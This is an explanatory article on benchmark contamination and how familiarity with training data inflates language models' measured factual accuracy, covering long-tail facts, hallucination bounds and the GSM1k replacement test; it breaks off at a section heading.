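# Why humanly checkable claims tend to be familiar to trained models

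## Why the claims people can check are often in the training data

To find out how far to trust a language model's factual answers, people check some of them, usually by looking them up. The document where they find the answer is often also in the model's training data. The model's score on checked answers can therefore be higher than its accuracy on questions whose answers nobody has written down.

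Suppose someone asks a model whether Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and whether a compound that a laboratory will make for the first time next month will dissolve in water. The award claim comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Anyone can confirm it in a minute, and the answer appears in text that developers could use for training. No text that existed during training holds the answer to the solubility question. The model may still get it right by reasoning from the structure of similar compounds, but a hundred correct replies about awards would be weak evidence about how often that reasoning works.

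### What a model takes from its training text

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous amount of text. The network assigns probabilities to each next word or word fragment, and the program adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the actual continuation more probable. Post-training uses further examples and feedback to turn the network into a useful assistant. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Opus 5.5 as a mix of publicly available online information, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data from other models.

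This procedure doesn't separate facts from skills, since the same weights hold both. A model has memorized particular training content if it has stored that content and can reproduce or use it without working it out. Memorization is hard to recognize from outside. A model that answers 144 when asked for 12 times 12 may have stored that line of a multiplication table or learned to multiply, and the reply looks the same either way. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) adds that people can get a model to produce almost any string, so the output alone doesn't prove that the string was stored.

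Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, though some papers define it more broadly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) includes paraphrases, translations and discussions of a test item. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) goes further and includes training examples that merely come from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a randomly split dataset. This last definition is too broad for judging whether a model saw an answer, because it would count ordinary practice material for a skill.

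A claim is familiar to a model if its answer, or a close equivalent, was in that model's training data. A documented claim can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another, partly because models have different training cutoffs, the dates after which no text entered their training data. For example, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.

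A single cutoff date doesn't fully describe what a model knows. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* lists two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its training data ran through July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several models predicted successive monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia pages. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models predicted versions from around 2019 best because web crawls contain a lot of old text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past the stated date, and that user feedback collected after pretraining can leak later information. The tests in *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several models with more than one partial cutoff,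 possibly from different training stages. So when a claim is dated close to the cutoff, on either side, the date alone doesn't show whether the model is familiar with it.

### Three routes from checkable to familiar

The most direct reason is that people check claims against sources that are also training text, such as Wikipedia. Many large language models, perhaps all of them, have trained extensively on Wikipedia, according to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022). People who wrote questions for SimpleQA had to link a web page supporting each answer, and Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Google's FACTS benchmark includes closed-book questions, which models answer without access to search or documents. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues required that Wikipedia explicitly support every answer to these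 questions, because they assumed that every model had trained on it. Familiar questions suited their goal of measuring recall, but the results don't measure accuracy on facts in general.

Models can still fail to recall familiar facts. On those same questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Grok 4 Fast 15.8%. The scores are low partly because of how the questions were selected. FACTS kept questions that were hard for a set of open models, and SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. Still, no model would score 16% if a fact's presence in Wikipedia were enough for recall. The number of documents that mention a fact also matters a good deal, and Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on rare ones.

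Checkable claims also tend to be in the training data because test writers need to know the right answers, and published material is the easiest place to find them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues searched C4, a cleaned web crawl used to train several early models, for the contents of standard tests. One of these, QNLI, pairs a question with a Wikipedia sentence and asks whether the sentence contains the answer. They found 53.6% of the sentences in C4 word for word, but only 1.8% of the questions. Someone who searched only for the questions would have concluded that C4 contained almost none of the test. For this reason, the checklist in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) has test makers search training corpora for a benchmark's source materials as well as its items.

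Finally, people publish and discuss tests and their answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly copies of a new benchmark spread across code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for 24 benchmarks. They cut each test entry into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the entry "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered collection of web pages running to 2022, 27.7% of a sample from MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) was dirty. For SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia articles, they searched for the passages instead of the questions, and 40.1% were dirty. Those passages contain the answers, so this is another case of the answer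 key being in the training data.

In that corpus, 82.6% of the dirty entries appeared with the correct answer, in the same format as the test. Xu and colleagues traced copies to online quizzes built from a benchmark and to papers and blogs that quoted an item as an example. New tests have no dirty entries at first but gain them over time. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had none in DCLM-baseline and about 4 out of 448 in a crawl from January 2025. For the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, the count rose from none to 3 out of 30.

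These searches cover only web text. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, contamination can also come from post-training data that contains benchmark-like questions, or from developers who deliberately include benchmark data to rank higher on a leaderboard. *Measuring what Matters* treats contamination as likely even when developers act honestly.

However, many tests do not turn up in searches of training data. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four open training corpora for 82 datasets and did not find 67 of them. Xu and colleagues likewise found no contaminated entries for several benchmarks, including the commonsense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Searches for matching text miss reworded copies, so finding no match does not prove that a test is unfamiliar to a model. Rates in open corpora also do not carry over to a commercial model whose developer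 filters its data in ways outsiders cannot inspect. The share of familiar items could be near zero or very large, so researchers have to measure it for each test.

### Claims that people check without a document

A checkable claim is one whose truth people can establish now, by a document, a computation, a proof or an observation. Of these, only a document guarantees that the answer exists as text. Anyone with a calculator can verify the product of two twelve-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Coding tests are similar, since the grader runs the program and checks its behavior. Xu and colleagues found no dirty entries in DCLM-baseline for two such tests, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, though they searched for the problem statements and so would have missed a solution posted under a different wording. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, works equally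 well on new and old theorems, and AI systems have produced machine-checked proofs of new results. People check a forecast by waiting, and the answer comes into existence after the training cutoff.

These claims are still linked to familiarity, but more weakly. Once somebody posts a computed answer, it is documented too. Test makers like problems with known solutions because using them saves work. Researchers who don't want to wait a year to check a forecast can ask about past dates instead, but the outcomes may already be in the training data, and blurry cutoffs make that hard to rule out.

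### How much familiarity adds to a score

How far does all this raise a measured accuracy? Call the claims that people have checked the checked claims, and the ones they want to rely on the target claims. Let a share f of the checked claims be familiar to the model, and a share g of the target claims. Assume for now that in both groups the model is right with probability a_F on familiar claims and a_N on unfamiliar ones. Each group's accuracy is a weighted average:

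accuracy on checked claims = f·a_F + (1 − f)·a_N

accuracy on target claims = g·a_F + (1 − g)·a_N

Inflation is the amount by which accuracy on checked claims exceeds accuracy on the target claims. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

inflation = (f − g)(a_F − a_N).

As an invented but plausible example, suppose 80% of the checked claims and 10% of the target claims are familiar to the model, and it is right on 95% of familiar claims and 60% of unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88% on the checked claims, but 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 63.5% on the target claims. Even if the checker makes no errors, the 88% overstates accuracy on the target claims by 24.5 points, which is the difference in the share of familiar claims (0.7) times the difference in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar claims (0.35).

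Inflation is zero if f equals g, so that the checked claims are as familiar as the target claims, or if a_F equals a_N, so that having seen the answer makes no difference to the model's accuracy. The second can happen because the model can work out the answers without having seen them, or because it saw them and retained nothing. So a heavily contaminated test can still give a score that isn't inflated. Inflation can also be negative, as when someone tests a model on freshly written questions and then uses it to look up encyclopedia facts, where it does better than the test suggested.

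*When Benchmarks Leak* uses "inflated" for a different comparison, between a contaminated model and a clean one on the same test. If familiar and unfamiliar claims are equally hard, the clean model would score a_N, or 60%, on both, and the difference between the models would be f(a_F − a_N), or 28 points. The two quantities are equal when none of the target claims is familiar.

If unfamiliar claims are also harder, and to the same degree in both groups, the formula still gives an inflation of 24.5 points. But part of the 35-point difference between a_F and a_N then comes from difficulty. The familiarity gap, meaning the accuracy advantage on familiar claims over unfamiliar claims of equal difficulty, is therefore smaller than 35 points.

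If instead the unfamiliar target claims are harder than the unfamiliar checked ones, the inflation grows. If accuracy on those target claims is lower by d, the inflation becomes (f − g)(a_F − a_N) + (1 − g)d. With d at 10 points, overall accuracy on the target claims falls to 54.5% and inflation rises to 33.5 points. This seems likely in practice, since one reason nobody has written down an answer is that the question is hard.

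### Separating familiarity from difficulty

One way to look for a familiarity gap is to compare a model's scores on old and new test items. Suppose it gets 88% on a test from three years ago and 70% on one written last month. The 18-point drop might come from familiarity, a harder new test, or both. An easier new test could also hide a real gap. Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale* that exposed and unexposed items may also differ in format and popularity. Popularity especially complicates comparisons of exam problems, because the ones people copy most are often standard exercises that a model could solve without having seen them.

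To get around this, Singh kept the tasks fixed and varied which answers the models had seen. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, half database queries and half Python functions. Each task offered four candidate values, and a private registry determined which was correct, so a model could not work out the answer from the task itself. For each combination of model and programming domain, he trained two adapters (small sets of additional weights), one on the registry entries for half of the tasks and the other on the entries for the rest. Every task therefore had a score from a model that had seen its answer and a score from a matching model that had not.

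Without exposure, accuracy was at chance, between 24.7% and 25.0%. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The largest gain was for Gemma 4 31B on database queries, from 25.0% to 35.7%. The gains barely changed when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and they were still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he restructured the tables or functions around the same fact.

Exposure can therefore cause a higher score, since difficulty is ruled out as the explanation. But even heavy exposure may have only a modest effect. Each registry entry appeared 64 times in the training data, in two formats, and the best model still got almost two thirds of those tasks wrong. The size of the effect is specific to this set-up, in which Singh ran the adapters at reduced strength, so it can't be used to correct other scores. His unexposed tasks are also an extreme version of undocumented claims, because reasoning could not help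 with them at all, whereas it might help with the compound in the laboratory.

A search of the training data can help show whether a model saw the answer, and an experiment like Singh's can help show whether seeing it raised the model's score. Neither measures the model's accuracy on undocumented claims, which also depends on how hard those claims are.

### An early warning from research on weak supervision

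Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) met a version of this difficulty in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they studied how humans could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the human supervisor, having it label examples and then training a strong model on those imperfect labels. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is the strong model's improvement over its weak supervisor divided by the improvement it achieves when trained on correct labels. When GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 public language datasets. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, strong models usually recovered only about a tenth.

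Burns and colleagues listed pretraining leakage among the weaknesses of this design. GPT-4's pretraining text contained many examples of people doing the tasks being tested. They thought it highly likely that it included, in some form, simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the 22 datasets. The weak labels may therefore have done little more than direct the model to something it had already learned from human examples. Knowledge beyond the human level would have no such examples behind it and might be harder to draw out, so the results could be "overly optimistic". Their concern was how easily training brings out an ability, which differs slightly from accuracy on a list of claims, but both problems arise because researchers score tasks that humans can answer, and humans have written many of those answers down.

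The gap between the two results is consistent with this worry, since the language datasets were public and the preference data was proprietary. But the tasks also differ in many other ways, and Burns and colleagues did not settle what caused the gap.

Burns and colleagues partly answered this objection with an experiment in image recognition. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which learn from images without labels, so no human answers could have leaked in during pretraining. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to label 40,000 ImageNet pictures, trained a simple classifier on top of each frozen DINO model with those labels, and tested on 10,000 other pictures. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of them. The smaller student reached 60.7%, against 63.7% when trained with correct labels, and the larger one reached 64.2%, against 74.9%. The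 students therefore recovered 57.8% and 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy they reached with correct labels.

So a student can outdo its supervisor on a task for which it never saw a labelled answer. The experiment doesn't show how much leakage contributed to the GPT-4 results, and it concerns categories of object that people recognize easily. The more capable student also recovered the smaller share, which is a little discouraging. Burns and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept and asked for more systematic work. Awano and Suzuki (2026) later proved, in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that in two-layer networks weak supervision can draw out what a strong model learned in pretraining, but their proof assumes that the model already has the relevant knowledge and doesn't address where that knowledge came from.

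## Facts about people and places, from famous to obscure

Facts about named people and places are a convenient starting point because researchers can count how often a training corpus mentions them. A few of these facts appear often in web text, but most appear rarely, and researchers call the rare ones the long tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also classes specialist knowledge, poorly digitized history and languages with little text online as part of the long tail. The best measurements, though, come from trivia-style questions with short answers.

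### Counting the documents behind a question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how many training documents could have taught a model the answer to each question in two standard tests. They searched for documents that mention a pair of entities, meaning named people, places or things, because searching for the question's wording would miss most of the relevant documents. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" the pair is Dante and Florence, and any document that mentions both counts as relevant.

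To find the pairs, they used an entity linker, a program that matches phrases in a text to entries in a database, so that "Florence" and "City of Florence" lead to the same entry. They ran it on 2.1 terabytes of text from five training corpora, and on the questions and answers in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. They then counted the documents that mentioned both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer.

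The counts of relevant documents are rough, because many of the documents counted don't answer the question. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. A count of 100 therefore includes about 33 documents that give the answer. The counts are still accurate enough to compare questions whose counts differ by factors of ten.

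Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. The other models showed the same pattern on both tests. Many TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so a model's average score mostly reflects its accuracy on widely covered facts.

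This kind of plot can also help detect whether a model depends on having seen the answers. If accuracy climbs with document count, it probably does. If the curve is flat, the model may be working the answers out, guessing well, or already recalling everything on the test. The method requires access to the training text, which most developers don't publish, but a substitute corpus may work instead. For TriviaQA questions, the counts in the five corpora had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with one another. Newer tools also find the documents more reliably. In a check on 60 entities, 88% to 99% of the passages retrieved with *LMEnt* (2025), an index of the text that mentions each entity, were correct matches, depending on the settings.

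The correlation could have other causes, so Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web crawl. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of relevant document counts (one to ten, ten to 100, and so on), deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining data. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had only a few, the two models hardly differed, because the first was already poor at them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall and may explain a small part of the drop. Most of the drop is hard to explain without the deletions, since both models were tested on the same questions.

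The curve does not cover undocumented claims, because Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero. They reasonably assumed that the linker had made a mistake in those cases. Even the rarest facts they kept therefore have some apparent support in the corpus.

### Popularity as a substitute for counting

When a model's training text is secret, researchers can't count how often a subject appears in it, so they need a substitute measure. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They built a set of about 14,000 questions, called PopQA, by filling in templates for 16 relationships, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, with facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia.

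The strongest model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular ones. Two GPT-Neo models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000. Greater size therefore helped very little on the least popular questions, though it helped a lot on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy on rare questions rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. But by extending that trend, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, which is over five million times the size of its largest version.

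Some of the 19% probably doesn't come from memory. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models can guess certain relationships, such as a person's nationality from their name, and that "red" is a decent answer to a question about color. On questions about countries, accuracy was high and had no clear relation to popularity. Accuracy on unfamiliar claims therefore depends heavily on whether the answer follows a pattern, and a single figure for "rare facts" mixes claims a model can infer with claims it could know only from reading them.

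### What a test with a reference page leaves out

Obscurity is a problem both for the model and for the person checking it, who needs a source. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for short biographies, broke each one into single statements, and had people check them against English Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, but its score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most in training corpora to 16% for the rarest.

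All 183 people in the sample had Wikipedia pages, because the biographies had to be checked against those pages. This excluded people too obscure for Wikipedia, and the trend within the test suggests that ChatGPT would have done badly on them.

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested part of that suggestion on 7,917 entities from real conversations between users and chatbots. Of these, 52% had no Wikipedia page among their sources, so Zhao and colleagues used the top ten web results for each name as evidence. They compared eight models using a strict score, which gives credit for an entity only if every statement about it is correct. All eight did worse on entities without Wikipedia pages, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most. A checker who relied on Wikipedia would therefore have missed about half of the entities, and the models made more errors on that half. Zhao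 and colleagues also had to exclude any entity that had no usable web page left after cleaning.

Requiring a usable reference page can exclude most entities. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test covering rivers, natural disasters and car models. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, but only 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page, and only 17,783, about one in 24, have a page that editors don't mark as a stub (too short and incomplete). Braslavski and colleagues excluded stubs because a page of one or two sentences can't support a check, and they acknowledged that this tilted the sample toward popular entities. Even among the remaining rivers, the share of GPT-5's statements that Wikipedia didn't support rose from 26% for the most-viewed rivers to 50% for the least-viewed.

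Test writers run into a similar limit when they ask a model to write the questions. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) prompted GPT-5 to write questions at each of seven levels of obscurity. About 82% of the questions belonged in the two easiest levels, whatever level the prompt asked for. Li had to use Wikidata and databases of research papers for the harder levels.

Each of these filters makes the checked claims more familiar and leaves the target claims as they were, so it adds to the inflation.

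### Whether obscure facts are harder to state or to grade

One objection is that familiarity may have little to do with this. Questions about obscure things may be harder, or graders may treat the answers less fairly.

Kandpal and colleagues checked the first possibility by measuring human accuracy. Five raters had answered each question in Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them, so the researchers could score one rater against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so were GPT-Neo models when given the right Wikipedia paragraph. This is probably because questions about rare entities tend to be simple and the pages short. The results show that the questions themselves are clear enough, though they don't prove that rare facts are equally easy to memorize, since reading an answer off a page is a different task from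 recalling it.

Grading is a more serious worry, because a checker who can't find a true statement in the source will mark it as unsupported, and sources contain less about obscure entities. In an example from Min and colleagues, checkers rejected the statement that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul* because it wasn't on his own Wikipedia page, although it was on the page for *Românul*. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the statements that their automatic grader had rejected for three models and found that between 19% and 27% of the rejections were mistakes. Shared names are also a problem. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a correct description of the wrong one counts as an error.

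The choice of evidence can considerably change the accuracy gap between famous and obscure subjects. When Braslavski and colleagues added Wikipedia search results to each river's own page, GPT-5's score on obscure rivers rose from 50% to 53% and its score on famous ones fell from 74% to 66%. The gap shrank from 24 points to 13, mostly because of the lower score on famous rivers. For those, the river's own page had probably been sufficient and the extra pages interfered, so the narrower gap isn't clearly the more accurate one.

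Bad grading seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, though nobody has measured the error rate separately for obscure entities. If 26% of the rejections were mistakes for famous and obscure rivers alike, which is near the top of the range that Zhao and colleagues found, correcting them would raise GPT-5 from 74% to about 81% on famous rivers and from 50% to 63% on obscure ones. That still leaves a gap of 18 points. To close it completely, more than 60% of the rejections on obscure rivers would have to be wrong.

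Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths in the models' answers with the figures in Wikidata, a check that needs no judgment about supporting text. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) was 51 km for the most popular rivers and 99 km for the least popular, even though popular rivers are generally longer. For Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, the average error grew from about 7% of the river's length to 63%. Some of the Wikidata figures are wrong. For instance, it listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, where Wikipedia said 156. Still, the models do worse on less popular rivers even when the grading is plain arithmetic. Grading probably accounts for some of the measured drop in accuracy, but not most of it.

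### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare facts even when the training data contains no mistakes. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts. It starts from the number of such facts missing from the training data.

Wartime codebreaking supplied a way to estimate that number. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), I. J. Good and Alan Turing met a similar problem while attacking the German Enigma cipher. They estimated the chance that the next item drawn will be new as the fraction of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. For example, if you pull a random statement from a pile of statements about birthdays, the rest of the pile will lack that person's birthday only if the statement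 was the only one about it. So if 20% of the statements are each the only one about that person's birthday, about 20% of new statements from the same source should concern people missing from the pile.

Kalai and Vempala assume that a model trained on the pile is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. Since 20% of real statements concern birthdays outside the pile, a calibrated model must also produce such statements about 20% of the time. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of these statements will be false. The fraction of facts that appear once, known as the singleton rate, is therefore approximately a lower bound on the model's error rate for facts of that kind.

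The bound uses singletons only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, so it would hold even if a model memorized every singleton.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For an invented example, take 100 million training examples about birthdays, of which 20 million are the only ones about their person. Then s is 0.20, the term 2/E is 2/364 or 0.005, and the third term is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore give a wrong date for at least 18% of questions. With only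 one million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed error falls to about 8%. On true-or-false questions E is 1, so the formula subtracts 2 and guarantees nothing.

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact can be stated in only one way, that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, and that users' questions cover the same mix of subjects as the training data. If the data has errors or facts come in many wordings, Kalai and colleagues expect more mistakes than the bound requires. If the facts follow a pattern, as nationalities do, a model can do better. Calibration is a plausible assumption for a base model, which has only been through pretraining. If δ were far from zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce its training loss, so ordinary training tends to push δ down.

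Experiments broadly agree with the theory. In simulations with controlled data, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the model became less calibrated and its false statements fell, in some cases by half. *Innovation* (2026) proves a related bound based on how much of a model's output goes beyond its training data. If true statements are rare among unseen statements, and no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others, most of what the model adds will be false.

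The bound is only a minimum, and real models make many more errors. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get wrong facts that appear several times in the data. Yet BLOOM-176B missed three quarters of the questions that had about ten relevant documents. Limited capacity and imperfect training presumably explain much of this.

The argument also applies only to facts that people do write down but that happen to be missing from a particular corpus. If nobody has ever written down a person's birthday, a model that has to name a date will be right about once in 365 tries.

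### What abstention and search change

A model asked for a date can say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that had a fixed list of questions and answers and said "I don't know" to everything else would never make a false statement. It would also be badly calibrated in their sense, so their theorem doesn't rule it out. They partly blame grading for the persistence of false answers. Most popular tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

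Models that decline to answer questions about rare facts make fewer errors without knowing any more, so their scores can be misleading. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported statements, 93.4%, against 92.3% for GPT-4o. But Haiku answered for only 73% of the entities, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. On the 5,891 entities that all five of the top models answered, GPT-4o led by 95.1% to 93.7%. Haiku had gained its overall lead by declining the harder cases. Leaving declined questions out of a score therefore filters out harder cases, as does requiring each entity to have a Wikipedia page.

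Search lets a model read an answer instead of recalling it, which helps most where recall is weakest. Mallen and colleagues added one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph before each question. With this paragraph, a GPT-Neo model of only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of all questions, but on another 10% it turned a right answer into a wrong one, usually because the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer. Mallen and colleagues got the best results by retrieving only for less popular subjects.

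Web search narrows the accuracy gap between famous and obscure subjects but doesn't remove it, because search engines also do better on well-covered subjects. PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71.5% on the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, well above ChatGPT, but its score still fell by half between the best-known people and the least-known. Search engines can only find what somebody has written, so for undocumented claims they can return related material at best.

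### Rare facts in current models

Most of these numbers come from models that are now several years old. The table also includes results from 2026 studies of newer models. The rows cover different subjects and define obscurity differently, so they can't be read as a single trend over time.

| Study | Model and measure | Best-covered group | Least-covered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | BLOOM-176B, trivia answers correct | above 55% | 25% |
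| Min and colleagues | ChatGPT, statements about people supported | 80% | 16% |
| Braslavski and colleagues | GPT-5, statements about rivers supported | 74% | 50% |
| Braslavski and colleagues | GPT-5, statements about disasters supported | 88% | 63% |
| Braslavski and colleagues | GPT-5, statements about car models supported | 77% | 63% |
| *Beyond Questions* | DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 63% | 51% |
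| *Beyond Questions* | GPT-5.4, precision | 79% | 76% |
| *Beyond Questions* | GPT-5.4, recall | 39% | 24% |

The last three rows come from *Beyond Questions* (2026), which divided 600 entities into three groups by how many statements Wikidata has about them. Precision is the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the known facts that it states. GPT-5.4's precision barely depends on an entity's popularity, but its recall is much lower for obscure entities. It seems to state fewer facts about them, where older models would have made more up. This is better for users, since an omission does less harm than an invented fact. But the model still knows, or at least produces, much less about obscure entities, and someone who looked only at precision would miss most of that difference.

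Li's results suggest that the improvement in recall comes mainly from larger models. He asked 201 models questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among open models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. At a fixed size, newer models gained about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. If factual recall had improved as fast as general capability per parameter, the gain would have been about ten times larger. Li may have biased the results toward this conclusion by dropping questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. But the conclusion makes sense, because better training methods can teach a small model to reason, while an arbitrary fact takes up capacity however good the training is. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name both the field and one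 real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test whether models lack rare facts or fail to retrieve them. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse (asking who did something rather than what a person did). They counted a fact as recalled only if most of the model's replies to each question were correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning, leading models still failed to recall 25% to 33%.

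For the leading models, the gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 points in recall. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning helped especially with rare facts. So for large models, seeing a fact a few times may be enough to store it, with further mentions making it easier to recall. Small models are probably different. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at questions that Mistral-7B had answered confidently and wrongly, and ranked every possible next word fragment by the probability the model gave it. For obscure subjects, the true answer had a median rank of 42 and fell outside the top 100 in about a third of cases. For common subjects, the median rank across the small models tested was 5 or 6.

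The gap between famous and obscure subjects thus persists in current models, though it is smaller than it was for ChatGPT in 2023, at least in precision. The storage figure of 95% to 98% covers only facts from Wikipedia, which Calderon and colleagues chose because developers are likely to prioritize it in training, so even the rare facts they tested were probably familiar to the models. An equally obscure fact that isn't on Wikipedia, such as the length of one of the roughly 385,000 rivers without an English page, might not be stored at all.

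## Public mathematics tests and newly written replacements

A model may work out the answer to an arithmetic problem it has never read, which it can't do for a person's birthday. So finding a mathematics test in the training data doesn't show whether the score is too high. Researchers have instead compared accuracy on public problems with accuracy on new ones of the same kind, and have checked whether models reproduce the public ones from memory.

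### A matched copy of GSM8K

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By June 2024 developers were reporting scores above 95%, and many people suspected that this was partly due to memorization. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people about $180,000 to write and check GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to resemble the old ones.

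The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so most of the effort went into matching them. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many, without help from a language model. Zhang and colleagues requested problems with each step count in the proportion they had estimated for GSM8K. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team removed any problem where their answer differed from it. These checks and a final audit cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, which can make them harder for models, so the team removed another 170 to match the answer sizes.

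To check how well GSM1k matched GSM8K, the team gave 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for spotting the odd one out. They were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In another test, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. GSM1k therefore looks no harder than GSM8K, and if it is slightly easier, the losses below understate the familiarity gap a little. The team also tested two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed and found little difference between the sets. This check is limited because one of the models, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either set and so could hardly have shown a difference.

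### Which models lost accuracy

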